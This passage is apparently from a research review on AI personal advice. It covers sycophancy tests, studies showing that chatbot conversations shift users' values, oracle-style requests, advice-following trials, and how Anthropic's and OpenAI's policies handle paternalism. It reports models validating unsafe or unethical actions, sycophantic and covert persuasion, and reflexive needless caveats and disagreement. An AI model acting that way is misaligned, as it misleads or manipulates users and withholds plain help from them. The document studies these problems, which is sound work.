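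Early research looked mostly at factual questions, where a tester can check whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. Personal advice rarely has a correct answer to check against, so newer tests measure validation instead. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes one such test, ELEPHANT, which measures how much a model confirms the image users want to have of themselves. The overview also cites a finding that AI systems validate people's actions more often than other people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical.

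Another approach is to ask people how sycophantic a conversation seems. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) did this with 877 participants and found three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Participants liked excitement, disliked obsequiousness and had mixed views of uncritical agreement. Chatbots rated as more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic, so ratings like these can't fully separate a model that comforts the user about the birthday from one that agrees the brother is heartless.

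*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) kept the user's situation the same and changed only how the user talked about it. Models often became more sycophantic when the user sought validation or applied emotional pressure, and less so when the prompt raised the opposite view or warned against sycophancy. The furious user would therefore be more likely to get agreement than a calm user with the same brother, despite needing the objection more.

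### What sycophantic advice does to decisions

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people who got advice about a conflict from a sycophantic model with people who got it from a non-sycophantic one. Those who got sycophantic advice were 28% less willing to repair the relationship when they considered a hypothetical chat and 10% less willing when they chatted live, possibly because the sycophantic model prompted them less often to consider the other person's point of view.

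These figures compare two kinds of AI, so they don't show whether people would have done better with no AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that had no chat. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with a model or didn't, and then decided.

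The model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet people who began with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed before or alongside the study, 82.3% predicted that the advice would push people further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the model more sycophantic, the gap narrowed less, but it still wasn't significantly wider than without a chat. They attribute this to people expecting some flattery, discounting it and using the information that remains.

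This is reassuring for decisions with a correct answer, where the chats also made people more accurate. It is harder to interpret for decisions about sharing money, because two people may lean in opposite directions because their values differ. Advice that brings their decisions closer together might be giving each of them a fact they had neglected, or it might be drawing both away from what they care about. Participants became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but they could have been wrong.

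The way a user leans is also evidence of what they value. If a user leans towards giving generously, an adviser has some reason to explore the case for generosity first, so part of the 29-point difference may be legitimate. A tester could separate respect for the user's values from agreement with the user by stating those values and then changing only which way the user leans.

The two studies also disagree about whether companies have an incentive to make their models more flattering. The 2025 study concludes that they do, because sycophancy suits users' immediate preferences and encourages them to rely on AI. Conlon and Schwardmann found that users considered the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable. Both could be right if people like some validation but dislike too much of it. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies,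 and found that their standard model was about as sycophantic as average and that sycophancy wasn't rising over time.

### Right reasons, opposite advice

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested whether people choosing an adviser care about its reasons as well as whether it recommends what they already favour. They had 121 people in the United States and Britain fill in a 21-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire, then showed each person eight everyday dilemmas.

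Each dilemma involved two opposing values. In one, the user could go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation, so caring for others conflicted with achievement. Language models helped select the dilemmas from a pool of 200 and wrote four replies to each, one for each combination of option and value. Human annotators checked that readers could tell which option each reply recommended and which value it used to justify the recommendation.

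Participants saw three of the four replies, each from a different chatbot. The following replies to the party dilemma were for someone who ranked caring above achievement.

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reason aligned | Go to the party | Being there shows the friend that you care | 31% |
| Decision aligned only | Go to the party | Turning up shows competence and builds your reputation | 29% |
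| Reason aligned only | Stay at home | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself | 40% |

Each adviser kept the same role throughout, and participants chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision. They most often chose the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. It was chosen more often than the fully aligned adviser, by 8 points, and the adviser that shared only their decision, by 10 points. Both differences were statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative when it appeals to something they care about.

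A simpler explanation is that the researchers inferred the "aligned" decision from the questionnaire and never asked participants what they would do. Someone who cares deeply about friends may still think this presentation matters more than this party. The only adviser recommending that they stay at home would be the one labelled as disagreeing with them.

The numbers fit this explanation closely. Suppose people ignored the reasons and chose an adviser that recommended what they already wanted to do. If the questionnaire predicted their decision correctly 60% of the time, the two advisers recommending the predicted option would each get about 30% of the choices, and the third would get 40%. The actual shares were 31%, 29% and 40%. When two advisers recommended the same option, having the right reasons made no detectable difference to how often people chose them.

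The questionnaire could easily be wrong that often. Park and colleagues acknowledge that one value can motivate different actions and that their measure may not match the decisions people would make. For a third of the participants, the average gap between the two competing values was less than about one point on a six-point scale, so the questionnaire gave only a weak indication of which option they favoured. Asking participants for their own decision first would separate the two explanations. So would showing them the missing fourth reply, which recommends the opposite option and justifies it with the other value.

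Park and colleagues then asked which adviser, if any, participants would use for new tasks, without showing them what the advisers would say. The preference for the adviser with the opposite recommendation weakened. The balance shifted by 13 points towards the fully aligned adviser, though neither had a reliable lead. People may want an assistant to act as they would, even if they like being challenged when they ask for advice. But the tasks were also different, and participants had to guess how each adviser would handle them.

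The clearest result is that participants rejected all three advisers more often when choosing whom to let act for them (38% of choices) than when choosing whom to let draft a message (27%) or whom to consult (12%). Neither harder tasks nor real consequences can explain the rise from 12% to 38%, because consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, including making an apology and screening job candidates, and every choice was hypothetical.

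People with stronger value priorities were more likely to refuse help with consulting and drafting. For drafting, in which a system writes on the person's behalf, refusals rose from 16% in the third of participants with the weakest priorities to 41% in the third with the strongest. A system could also identify the values of this last group most easily.

### When advice should depart from what the user wants

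In the cases so far, the adviser has disagreed with the user only to serve a value the user holds. Sometimes an adviser has reason to hold back because of the value itself or the way the user wants to act on it.

The clearest reason to refuse a user's request is that it would harm other people. A father who puts his children first might ask for help in faking an address to get them into a better school. His value is admirable, but another child would lose the place. An adviser can refuse to help with the false address and still help him appeal the school placement or find other good schools. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from others whose interests it should still consider. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), rules out any use of the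 company's models to facilitate severe harms such as acts of violence.

Harm to the user is a weaker reason for refusing, because people may take risks with their own lives, but it is a strong reason to make sure they know the risk. The man who would rather die than have a toe amputated should be told plainly that the gangrene will probably kill him. Professional rules sometimes go further. For example, financial regulators tell advisers not to recommend more risk than a client can afford.

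A third difficulty is that people sometimes form values under pressure. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that people have fitted to their poor options. For example, a woman whose husband controls all their money might tell a chatbot that keeping the peace at home comes first, and ask how to resign from her job politely. Advice that faithfully served her stated value could leave her more dependent on him.

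But everybody gets their values from sources such as parents, religion and friends, and an outsider can easily mistake an unfamiliar tradition for coercion. It is safer to examine the person's situation than to judge the value. The chatbot could ask what would happen if she kept the job. If she says that her husband would be disappointed, she may simply have different priorities from the adviser. If she says that she is afraid of him, she needs help staying safe before she needs help with the resignation letter.

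The message to the brother is an example of the last difficulty, a conflict between what someone wants now and what they value after more thought. The considered view usually deserves more weight, but not always. Someone who has told themselves for ten years that loyalty to their employer comes first may realize during one furious evening that it no longer does. An adviser who always favored the considered view would tell them to wait until they were calm, even if they had just learned something true about their values.

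### The charge of paternalism

All this provides many excuses for a chatbot to substitute its own judgement for the user's. Doctors once overrode patients' judgement for the patients' own good, and a chatbot often has less information about the person than a doctor would. It gets one side of a story, usually in a conversation of a few minutes.

Appeals to what people would want on reflection are especially easy to abuse. A model could dismiss any wish by predicting that the user will change their mind, and the user cannot disprove that prediction. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

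One reply is that an adviser can object without overriding the user. The chatbot can mention the night shift, suggest waiting until morning, and still help with the message if the user wants to send it. The user then decides with more information. Keeping quiet about the night shift to avoid upsetting them would be more condescending, since it assumes they can't cope with disagreement.

A second reply is that the objection appeals to the user's own values. "You said that family comes first, and this would split it" gives the user a reason they can assess and reject, whereas "Forgiveness is healthier" relies on the adviser's view of how to live. An adviser may offer that view too, as long as it identifies the view as its own.

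Refusing to help with the false address does override the father's wishes, and neither reply defends that refusal. But the refusal protects another child, so it isn't paternalistic, though the father might object to it on other grounds.

The replies also fail if the adviser won't let the matter drop. A tireless chatbot that raises the same concern five times is applying pressure, even if each message is polite. Whether to raise a concern at all depends on what is at stake:

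raise the concern if chance of regret × harm if they regret it > annoyance of hearing it

Suppose one in five people would regret sending the furious message, and the harm would be 50 times as bad as the annoyance of a reminder. The expected harm is 0.2 × 50 = 10 times the annoyance, so the reminder is worthwhile. If the user were choosing a fruit basket, a bad choice might be no worse than the annoyance, and the adviser should just order the basket. These figures are guesses, but the comparison explains why an adviser should say more before an irreversible choice than before a trivial one.

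### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Both companies publish long documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic released its current constitution in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version rests on five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

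| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Users have the right to decide matters within their own life | Models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
| Wellbeing | Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic | Models should attend to the circumstances of the people affected |
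| Disagreement | Claude can voice concerns but should respect the user's wishes | Models can raise overlooked consequences and help users reflect, but shouldn't treat a predicted change of mind as a decision |

The constitution also distinguishes users' immediate wants from their final goals, as the table about the brother separates the wish from the value. Under it, Claude should avoid sycophancy and encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Its standard of honesty is stricter than that of ordinary good manners and rules out even the white lie of praising an unwelcome gift. But it also lists lecturing, needless warnings and condescension as faults.

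OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants to send an angry email but may not want to after thinking it over. The model can point out that the user might regret sending it, but the user still decides. Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people who are making a mistake and then letting them make it.

The companies differ more in emphasis than in how they want a model to act. Anthropic treats wellbeing as a consideration in its own right, alongside what the user wants. OpenAI's passage on reflection starts from what the user might decide with more information and time. If someone calmly chooses to work 80-hour weeks for a promotion, a model following either document could mention the likely harm to their health and would then help with the plan.

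Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says exactly how hard a model should push. Anthropic deliberately relies more on judgement than on rules. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers, and so don't show what the company wants in difficult cases. The woman who wants to resign is a difficult case because a model's first sentence to her might differ depending on whether it put her autonomy or her wellbeing first.

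### Do the models behave this way?

Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* says that Claude's outputs might not always meet the document's ideals. OpenAI has said that its models don't yet fully reflect the October revision, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters.

The finding that AI systems endorse unsafe or unethical actions more readily than people do is evidence of a gap between policy and behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are more encouraging. Their standard model gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, so about 38% of its arguments opposed that leaning. People's choices also converged more when the model gave a larger share of opposing arguments, so at least some users seem to have taken those arguments into account.

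Counting objections doesn't show whether a model makes the right ones, though. A model could give the furious user three reasons for caution, all about etiquette, and never mention their mother. To test the policies directly, one would have to check whether a model contradicts a user's belief or plan when the user's stated value requires it, and helps without objecting when it doesn't.

Training a model to avoid sycophancy might also make it disagree needlessly. In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) complains that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic add small disagreements and caveats even when the plain answer is yes. This is one user's impression, and Horn considers the habit less harmful than the flattery of an earlier model, GPT-4o. But a model with this habit could score well on a sycophancy test by quibbling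 over whether one missed birthday counts as neglect, and then write the furious message without mentioning the night shift.

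## Does talking to a model change the values it is meant to serve?

Suppose the person with the job offer tells a chatbot that their partner comes first. After talking it over with the chatbot, the person thinks their career should come first, and the chatbot recommends taking the job. The advice fits the person's values if a tester measures them after the conversation, but contradicts them if the tester measured them before it.

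If advice matches a person's values as measured after a conversation, the model may have fitted its advice to those values, or the conversation may have shifted the values towards the advice. But relying only on values measured beforehand isn't fair either, because a good conversation can help someone realise that they had their priorities wrong. To interpret either measurement, a tester has to know how and how much conversations change people's priorities.

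### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

Rahman and colleagues measured this in 200 American adults, divided into four groups of 50. In each of three rounds, everyone read someone else's dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and answered 19 of the 57 items in Schwartz's questionnaire, one for each value. One dilemma was the job offer. Another was about an 18-year-old who wants to become a personal trainer but whose stepfather wants him to study law. The third was about a 23-year-old who provides most of the care for a sibling with a learning disability but has signed a tenancy agreement for a home two hours away.

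AI was involved only in the second round. Before writing their advice, three groups chatted for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an option or argue for any value. The fourth group, the control, read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

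The main outcome was personal focus, which is a person's average score for openness to change and self-enhancement minus their average for conservation and self-transcendence. The researchers then compared how much each group had changed since the first round:

effect of chatting = change in the chat group − change in the control group

On the questionnaire's six-point scale, the effect was 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) for ChatGPT, 0.38 (0.46) for Claude and 0.31 (0.37) for Gemini. Shifts of this size would move someone from the median to about the 64th to 69th percentile. All four groups started out leaning towards social focus, and the three chat groups finished the second round leaning slightly towards personal focus.

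Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Ratings for self-transcendence, which includes caring, fell relative to people's other values but hardly changed in absolute terms. People had started to give more weight to success but had apparently not stopped caring about the partner.

The three chatbots didn't differ detectably in their effect. People's opinions of their chatbot also didn't predict how much their values changed, so users can't infer from liking and trusting a chatbot that it hasn't changed their priorities.

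Rahman and colleagues suggest that the shift reflects the individualistic Western values that earlier studies found in commercial models. That would fit the preference for growth over connection in models' default choices. But in all three dilemmas, the person asking for advice would gain from the more personal option, and anyone who thinks longer about how to help them may start to take their side. The chat groups spent about four minutes longer on the second round than the control group, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra time. Giving another group the same amount of time to discuss the dilemma with a friend, or to make notes alone, would help show how much the chatbot contributed.

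### Did the shift go away?

Nobody used AI in the third round, and the differences between the chat groups and the control group shrank to almost nothing (−0.06 to +0.08 points). Rahman and colleagues therefore call the shift temporary.

However, about a third of the narrowing came from the control group, where personal focus rose by 0.11 points. In the chat groups, it fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points. The chat groups' overall movement around Schwartz's circle was still about 60% as large as it had been straight after the chat. Perhaps advising on one dilemma after another gradually moves people towards personal focus even without a chat, and the chat only made it happen sooner.

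The study could also have missed a smaller lasting effect. The smallest difference it could reliably detect between two chatbots was 0.37 points, and the control group was no larger than the chatbot groups.

Even a brief shift matters if the person decides before it fades. As a rough illustration, suppose people would take the job whenever their personal focus outweighed their social focus. In the first round, the groups averaged about −0.38 on the difference between the two, with a standard deviation of 0.84. If scores follow a bell curve, about a third of people would take the job. Raising everyone's score by 0.38 would increase that to a half, so about one person in six would decide differently. They might change their minds again by the next day, but anyone who had already resigned from their old job might be unable to reverse the decision.

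The study can't show whether this happens, because the researchers didn't score which option people recommended. They did find that people's advice shared more words and ideas with their own chat than with another participant's chat about the same dilemma with the same model. So the conversations clearly influenced what people wrote, but they may not have changed anyone's conclusion.

### A change of values or of attention?

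Someone who has just spent ten minutes discussing promotions may rate the questionnaire's description of an ambitious person higher simply because ambition is on their mind. The shift partly faded and people's ratings for caring hardly fell, and both results fit this explanation.

Rahman and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which a recent conversation makes some values more prominent for a while. The shift could still be harmful, because the values active during a judgement best predict the choice. A change in attention might therefore alter a decision as much as a change in the person's values would.

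But the remedy would be different. If the person with the job offer has only lost sight of their partner's wishes, a reminder before they decide may be enough, but it won't change much if they have come to care less about those wishes. Researchers could test which has happened by showing half the participants one sentence about the neglected side just before the questionnaire and seeing whether the shift disappears for them.

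A value profile that a tester collects right after a chat partly reflects the chat itself. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the chat, separately from it, or again later. An assistant that infers values from a user's messages has a further problem, because its own replies influence those messages. If it guesses that someone cares about achievement, it may write more about careers. The person then replies about careers, and the assistant treats those replies as further evidence for its guess.

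Nobody yet knows whether such shifts accumulate in people who consult a chatbot every day. Deliberate exercises can have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute one, designed to strengthen people's concern for others, that still had a detectable effect four weeks later.

### Asking for a verdict

A model can influence people more when they ask it for a verdict than when they ask for help reaching their own. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how often people treat a model as an oracle, meaning an authority on subjective personal questions. They divided requests into four tasks, each with an oracle role and an alternative role for the model. The table illustrates their categories with the job offer and the brother who missed his mother's birthday.

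| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does his text mean he doesn't care?" | Contextualizer: "What are some ways to read his text?" |
| Judging what is right | Evaluator: "Am I being unfair to him?" | Deliberator: "How might each of us see this?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I take the job?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
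| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write him a message from me" | Editor: "Make my message calmer" |

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify messages from WildChat and from ThoughtTrace, a 2026 collection of conversations from 1,058 users. In both datasets, users asked for a verdict in more than 90% of the requests about understanding people or judging what is right. Requests about choosing an action or expressing oneself were split more evenly.

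Cheng and colleagues also built a tool that analyses people's chat histories to see how individuals' habits change. The 52 Americans who used it had sent 140,834 messages between December 2022 and August 2026. Among their subjective personal requests, the odds that a given person's request was of the oracle type rose by about 40% a year. At that rate, a person's share of oracle-type requests would rise from 50% to 58% in a year.

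This is limited evidence of a general trend. The donors regularly used AI for personal matters. Oracle requests didn't grow significantly as a share of all their messages, partly because the donors asked for less ghost-writing. The share of oracle requests in WildChat didn't change significantly either, although those conversations end in May 2024.

Before seeing their results, the donors ranked the ways they used AI, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common one. As a group, they ranked using the model as a deliberator second, but it was second to last in their messages. About two-thirds expressed surprise at their results, and one asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Twenty-three said they used AI more than they wanted to, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and four wanted to use it more. When asked to name one change they would make,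 19 said they would ask for fewer verdicts.

Some of this discomfort may come from the tool's labels for the two kinds of use, "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". Few people would be proud of the first. The researchers also didn't follow the donors to see whether they changed their habits.

People can ask a model for a verdict without obeying it. Cheng and colleagues note that people's reactions to a coin toss can reveal what they already wanted. Asking a model "Should I take the job?" can work the same way, since someone who is disappointed when the answer is yes has learned something about their priorities.

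Cheng and colleagues also found that telling a model the user wanted to work the matter out for themselves consistently reduced the number of verdicts it gave. But Rahman and colleagues had given their chatbots much the same role, and people's priorities still changed. Withholding a verdict leaves the choice to the user, but the conversation can still change the priorities behind that choice.

### Do people follow the advice, and does it help them?

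The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a trial of what people do after asking a model for advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) first reported results for 2,302 people who had talked to GPT-4o. A later version covers 6,474 British adults and adds Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. The figures given here for that version come from a Japanese summary, *AIに人生相談した結果？* (ぱふぅ家のホームページ, 2026).

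Participants talked to one of the models for 20 minutes. Some discussed a problem with their health, work or relationships, and the model had one of eight sets of instructions for these conversations. A control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% to 79% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. Even when the problem was very serious, 64% said so.

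These figures are less alarming next to those for the control group, who talked with the model only about their hobbies. In that group, 55.4% said they had followed the model's advice, so discussing a personal problem raised the figure by about 20 to 24 percentage points. Some people might also have done the same thing without the model. Someone who was already planning to see a doctor would count as having followed the model's advice if it told them to see one. A group that described their problems but received no advice would show how often this happens.

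Well-being rose straight after the conversation, both for people who had discussed a problem and for those who had talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later it had returned to its earlier level, and the first group was no better off than the second. The 2025 version instead reported that the advice temporarily lowered well-being. In both versions, the advice brought no lasting benefit beyond that of a casual chat. The results can't show how safe ordinary chatbots are, because the researchers screened out potentially harmful replies. Without the screening, 73 people in the larger trial might have seen at least one such reply.

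Well-being is also an imperfect measure of whether advice served someone's values. A person who turns down a job for their partner's sake may be no happier three weeks later but still be sure they did the right thing. Researchers could follow up by asking people whether they stand by the decision and whether their original reasons still seem good.

In the 2025 version, giving GPT-4o the participant's personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. These participants also reported higher well-being than those who received advice without personalisation. The advice may have been better, more persuasive or both, and persuasiveness is a concern because a profile of a person's values can help someone manipulate them. However, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) varied how well an AI justified its moral advice and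 found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice, according to *Tailored to you* (2026).

### When someone intends to persuade

Rahman and colleagues told their models not to argue for anything, but other researchers have studied models whose task is to change people's minds. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes a study of political persuasion with nearly 77,000 participants. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) that AI systems can persuade people more effectively than human experts can in short text conversations.

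Persuasion can also work without people noticing. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which people wrote with an AI assistant that researchers had set up to favour one side of a debate. The attitudes people reported afterwards leaned towards that side. Most participants were unaware of the influence, and warnings didn't reduce it. Suggestions from an interactive assistant also shifted attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text.

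Those experiments measured attitudes to particular issues, whereas Rahman and colleagues measured values. Someone may have formed an opinion about a policy over years of argument, while how they weigh their career against their partner may depend more on what they have just been thinking about. Nobody can convert a shift of 0.4 points on a values questionnaire into percentage points of support for a policy.

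The size of an influence also doesn't determine whether it is legitimate. A chatbot that openly argues for one side may change someone's views a lot, but it gives them a fair chance to discount its arguments or look for the other side, even if they don't always take it. Someone whose writing assistant secretly favours one side has no such chance. The users in Rahman and colleagues' study were in a similar position, even though nobody was trying to persuade them, because they had little reason to suspect that a neutral discussion would affect their priorities.

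### Influence and reflection

Good advice should sometimes change a person's priorities. The woman whose leukaemia returned before her grandchild's birth might have been surprised by how much the birth mattered to her. The 23-year-old who cares for a sibling may have spent so long meeting other people's needs that he has stopped considering his own, and a conversation that moved him towards personal focus could help him a great deal.

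The direction of a shift therefore can't show whether it came from reflection or from improper influence. Its duration can't show this either, because people may forget a real insight within a week and the effects of manipulation can last. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers instructed a chatbot to change people's moral judgements, and five minutes with it affected those judgements for two weeks.

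How the change came about matters more, as does whether the person would accept that influence if they knew about it. Suppose a chatbot asks the 23-year-old what he would tell a friend in his position, and he realises that he would tell the friend to go. He can examine that reason, and knowing that it came from a chatbot's question doesn't weaken it. But if he wants to go only because the chatbot listed the attractions of the new city first and at greatest length, learning this should make him doubt his new priorities, because another chatbot could have listed the sibling's needs first.

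Researchers could test whether people's priorities change because of how a model presents considerations or because people reflect on them. They could give two groups the same considerations but reverse the emphasis for one group. If people's priorities follow the emphasis, the presentation explains much of the change. If people who start with similar priorities reach similar conclusions under either emphasis, reflection is a better explanation.

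Encouraging people to reflect doesn't guarantee they will reflect well. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2025) describes an experiment in which 3,793 British and American adults faced four decisions that tend to produce known biases, such as continuing with a failing plan because of what it has already cost. One group saw AI advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI sometimes reduced people's biases, depending on its design and on the bias. Reflection on values is harder to assess because there may be no correct answer to compare it with.

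Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model's influence may be acceptable if it left people free to make up their own minds and helped them achieve what they wanted. Nobody can tell this from the user's question alone. A chatbot could help by asking about priorities at the start and returning to them before the user decides. It might tell the person with the job offer that they first put their partner ahead of their career but now seem to be doing the reverse, and ask what changed their mind. They might have a good reason, such as having realised that their partner dislikes his own job and could look for a better one in the new city. If they can't think of a reason, they would do well to wait a day before accepting.

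## How should a test be built so that its result can be trusted?

Suppose a chatbot tells the person with the job offer to turn it down and stay with their partner. To decide whether that was good advice, a tester needs a standard of correctness to compare it with. There are four main standards, and they can lead to different judgments of the same advice.

| Standard | The advice is right if it recommends | How it can mislead |
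|---|---|---|
| Explicit matching rule | The option that scores highest on the user's weights | The rule may leave out something important, such as the partner's health |
| Expert panel | What most careers advisers would suggest to someone with these priorities | The advisers may share priorities that the user doesn't |
| The user's own choice | What the user decides to do | The advice may have swayed the decision |
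| The user's later judgement | What the user is glad, a year later, to have done | The new employer may have gone bankrupt, which nobody could foresee |

A matching rule gives the most precise predictions. The congruence formula for voters, for instance, shows exactly when the recommended party should change. But a rule also gives higher scores to systems that work the same way it does. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed trials of 43 methods for helping patients work out what matters to them. Patients' choices were most often in line with their values when they used multicriteria decision analysis, in which patients rate how much each outcome matters and a program calculates which option fits best. Witteman and colleagues caution that this method resembles the measure researchers used to judge it. Similarly, a chatbot that ran the tester's own formula would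 score perfectly, even if the formula omitted what the user cared about most.

Experts can notice what a rule omits, but they often disagree, as the physicians in Chandak, Alkin and colleagues' study did. They are more useful when the tester asks which option, if either, better fits a stated priority, given the facts, than when the tester asks what the person should do. Keeping only the cases on which nearly all the experts agree makes the standard more reliable, but the test then provides little evidence about difficult cases.

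The user's own choice has the most authority, because it is their life. But if users choose after reading the advice, a chatbot that persuaded everyone would give advice that matched every user's choice. If they choose beforehand, they lack the facts the advice might have given them. A later judgement draws on experience, but only of one of the options.

Rules and experts are better for checking that advice changes in the right direction when a user's stated value changes, but users' choices and later judgements are better for finding out whether the advice helped them.

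### What research on decision aids has learned

Researchers have spent decades measuring whether patients' choices fit their values, mostly to evaluate decision aids. One of the best-known measures, published by the psychologist Theresa Marteau and colleagues in 2001, covers decisions about whether to have a screening test. Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, describe how it works. Eight multiple-choice questions measure what the person knows about the test, four items measure their attitude to having it, and the researchers record whether they have it. A choice counts as informed in only two cases:

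good knowledge + favourable attitude + has the test

good knowledge + unfavourable attitude + declines the test

A test's result can depend heavily on the cut-offs for "good" knowledge and a "favourable" attitude. The plan for one trial, *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography screening*, sets the threshold for a positive attitude at 24 on a scale from 6 to 30. A woman who scored 23, well above the midpoint of 18, would count as having a negative attitude, and if she intended to go for screening, her choice would count as uninformed. A trial of coaching for people with multiple sclerosis, *Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching*, defines adequate knowledge as the score that the top 30% of patients reach at the start, so most patients start out classed as inadequately informed, however much they know.

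Sprosen and colleagues report two further criticisms, that yes-or-no categories oversimplify a choice and that the measure leaves out how the person deliberated. Using the measure to test advice raises another problem, because a person's attitude to a medical test isn't a value. Someone might favour a scan because they want to know the worst early, or because their doctor seemed keen on it, and the measure doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

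People also tend to make choices they approve of, which can leave little room for even good advice from a chatbot to improve them. The review *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* found only one study that checked whether choices fitted personal values. In that study, choices fitted the values of 94.2% of people who used the decision aid and 92.7% of those in the comparison group.

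Few trials of decision aids check whether patients' choices fit their values. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, covers 209 trials, of which only 21 supplied data on this. Some trials that check this count the patients whose treatment matches what they said they wanted. Others test whether preferences predict treatment across the group, which can be true even when many patients get a treatment they didn't want. Suppose 60% of the women who most want to keep their breast have a lumpectomy, compared with 40% of other women. Preferences predict treatment, but 40% of the first group still had a mastectomy, the operation they hoped to avoid.

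Researchers more often measure how people feel about a decision. The Decisional Conflict Scale has 16 items, such as whether the person feels informed and clear about their values, and converts the answers to a score from 0 to 100. Scores below 25 indicate low conflict and those above 37.5 increased conflict. People's scores are fairly consistent when they take it again, with a correlation of 0.81. But a flattering chatbot could lower the score by making someone feel sure of a bad choice, and a good adviser could raise it by pointing out a conflict the person had missed.

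Regret has a similar weakness, since it depends partly on luck. In the Cochrane review, people who used decision aids were probably 1.75 times as likely to make choices that fitted their informed values, yet their regret was hardly different (1.23 points lower, 95% confidence interval 3.05 lower to 0.59 higher). In *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy*, a trial with patients considering an implanted heart pump, the intervention improved the fit between values and choices but made no significant difference to conflict or regret. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, also found a better fit without lower conflict or a clearer sense of one's values. A test that measured only conflict or regret would have missed both improvements.

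### One person, two answers

A test that compares advice with what people say about themselves also assumes that they would give the same answers again. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when they don't. It used an American survey that asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. In 41% of the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, that person's choice among the four answers changed. The 2008 financial crisis probably changed some people's minds, but the average answer hardly moved. In a smaller study with no crisis in between, 36% of 171 people changed their answer by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10 within six months.

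The researchers then built profiles of 800 of the households and gave each one to seven models twice, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer. Everything else in the profile, including age, income and wealth, stayed at its 2007 value. Each model recommended what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks.

Across all 800 households, the recommendation moved by an average of 10.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the steadiest model, and 16.3 for Mistral Large 4, the least steady. Among households whose answer had changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points, depending on the model. Sending an identical prompt twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so nearly all of the change came from the client's answer rather than randomness in the model.

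Some movement is right, because the answer does carry information about the client. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much by treating each answer as the person's true attitude plus noise. The share of a change in the answer that an adviser should act on is then:

share to act on = (r − f) ÷ (1 − f)

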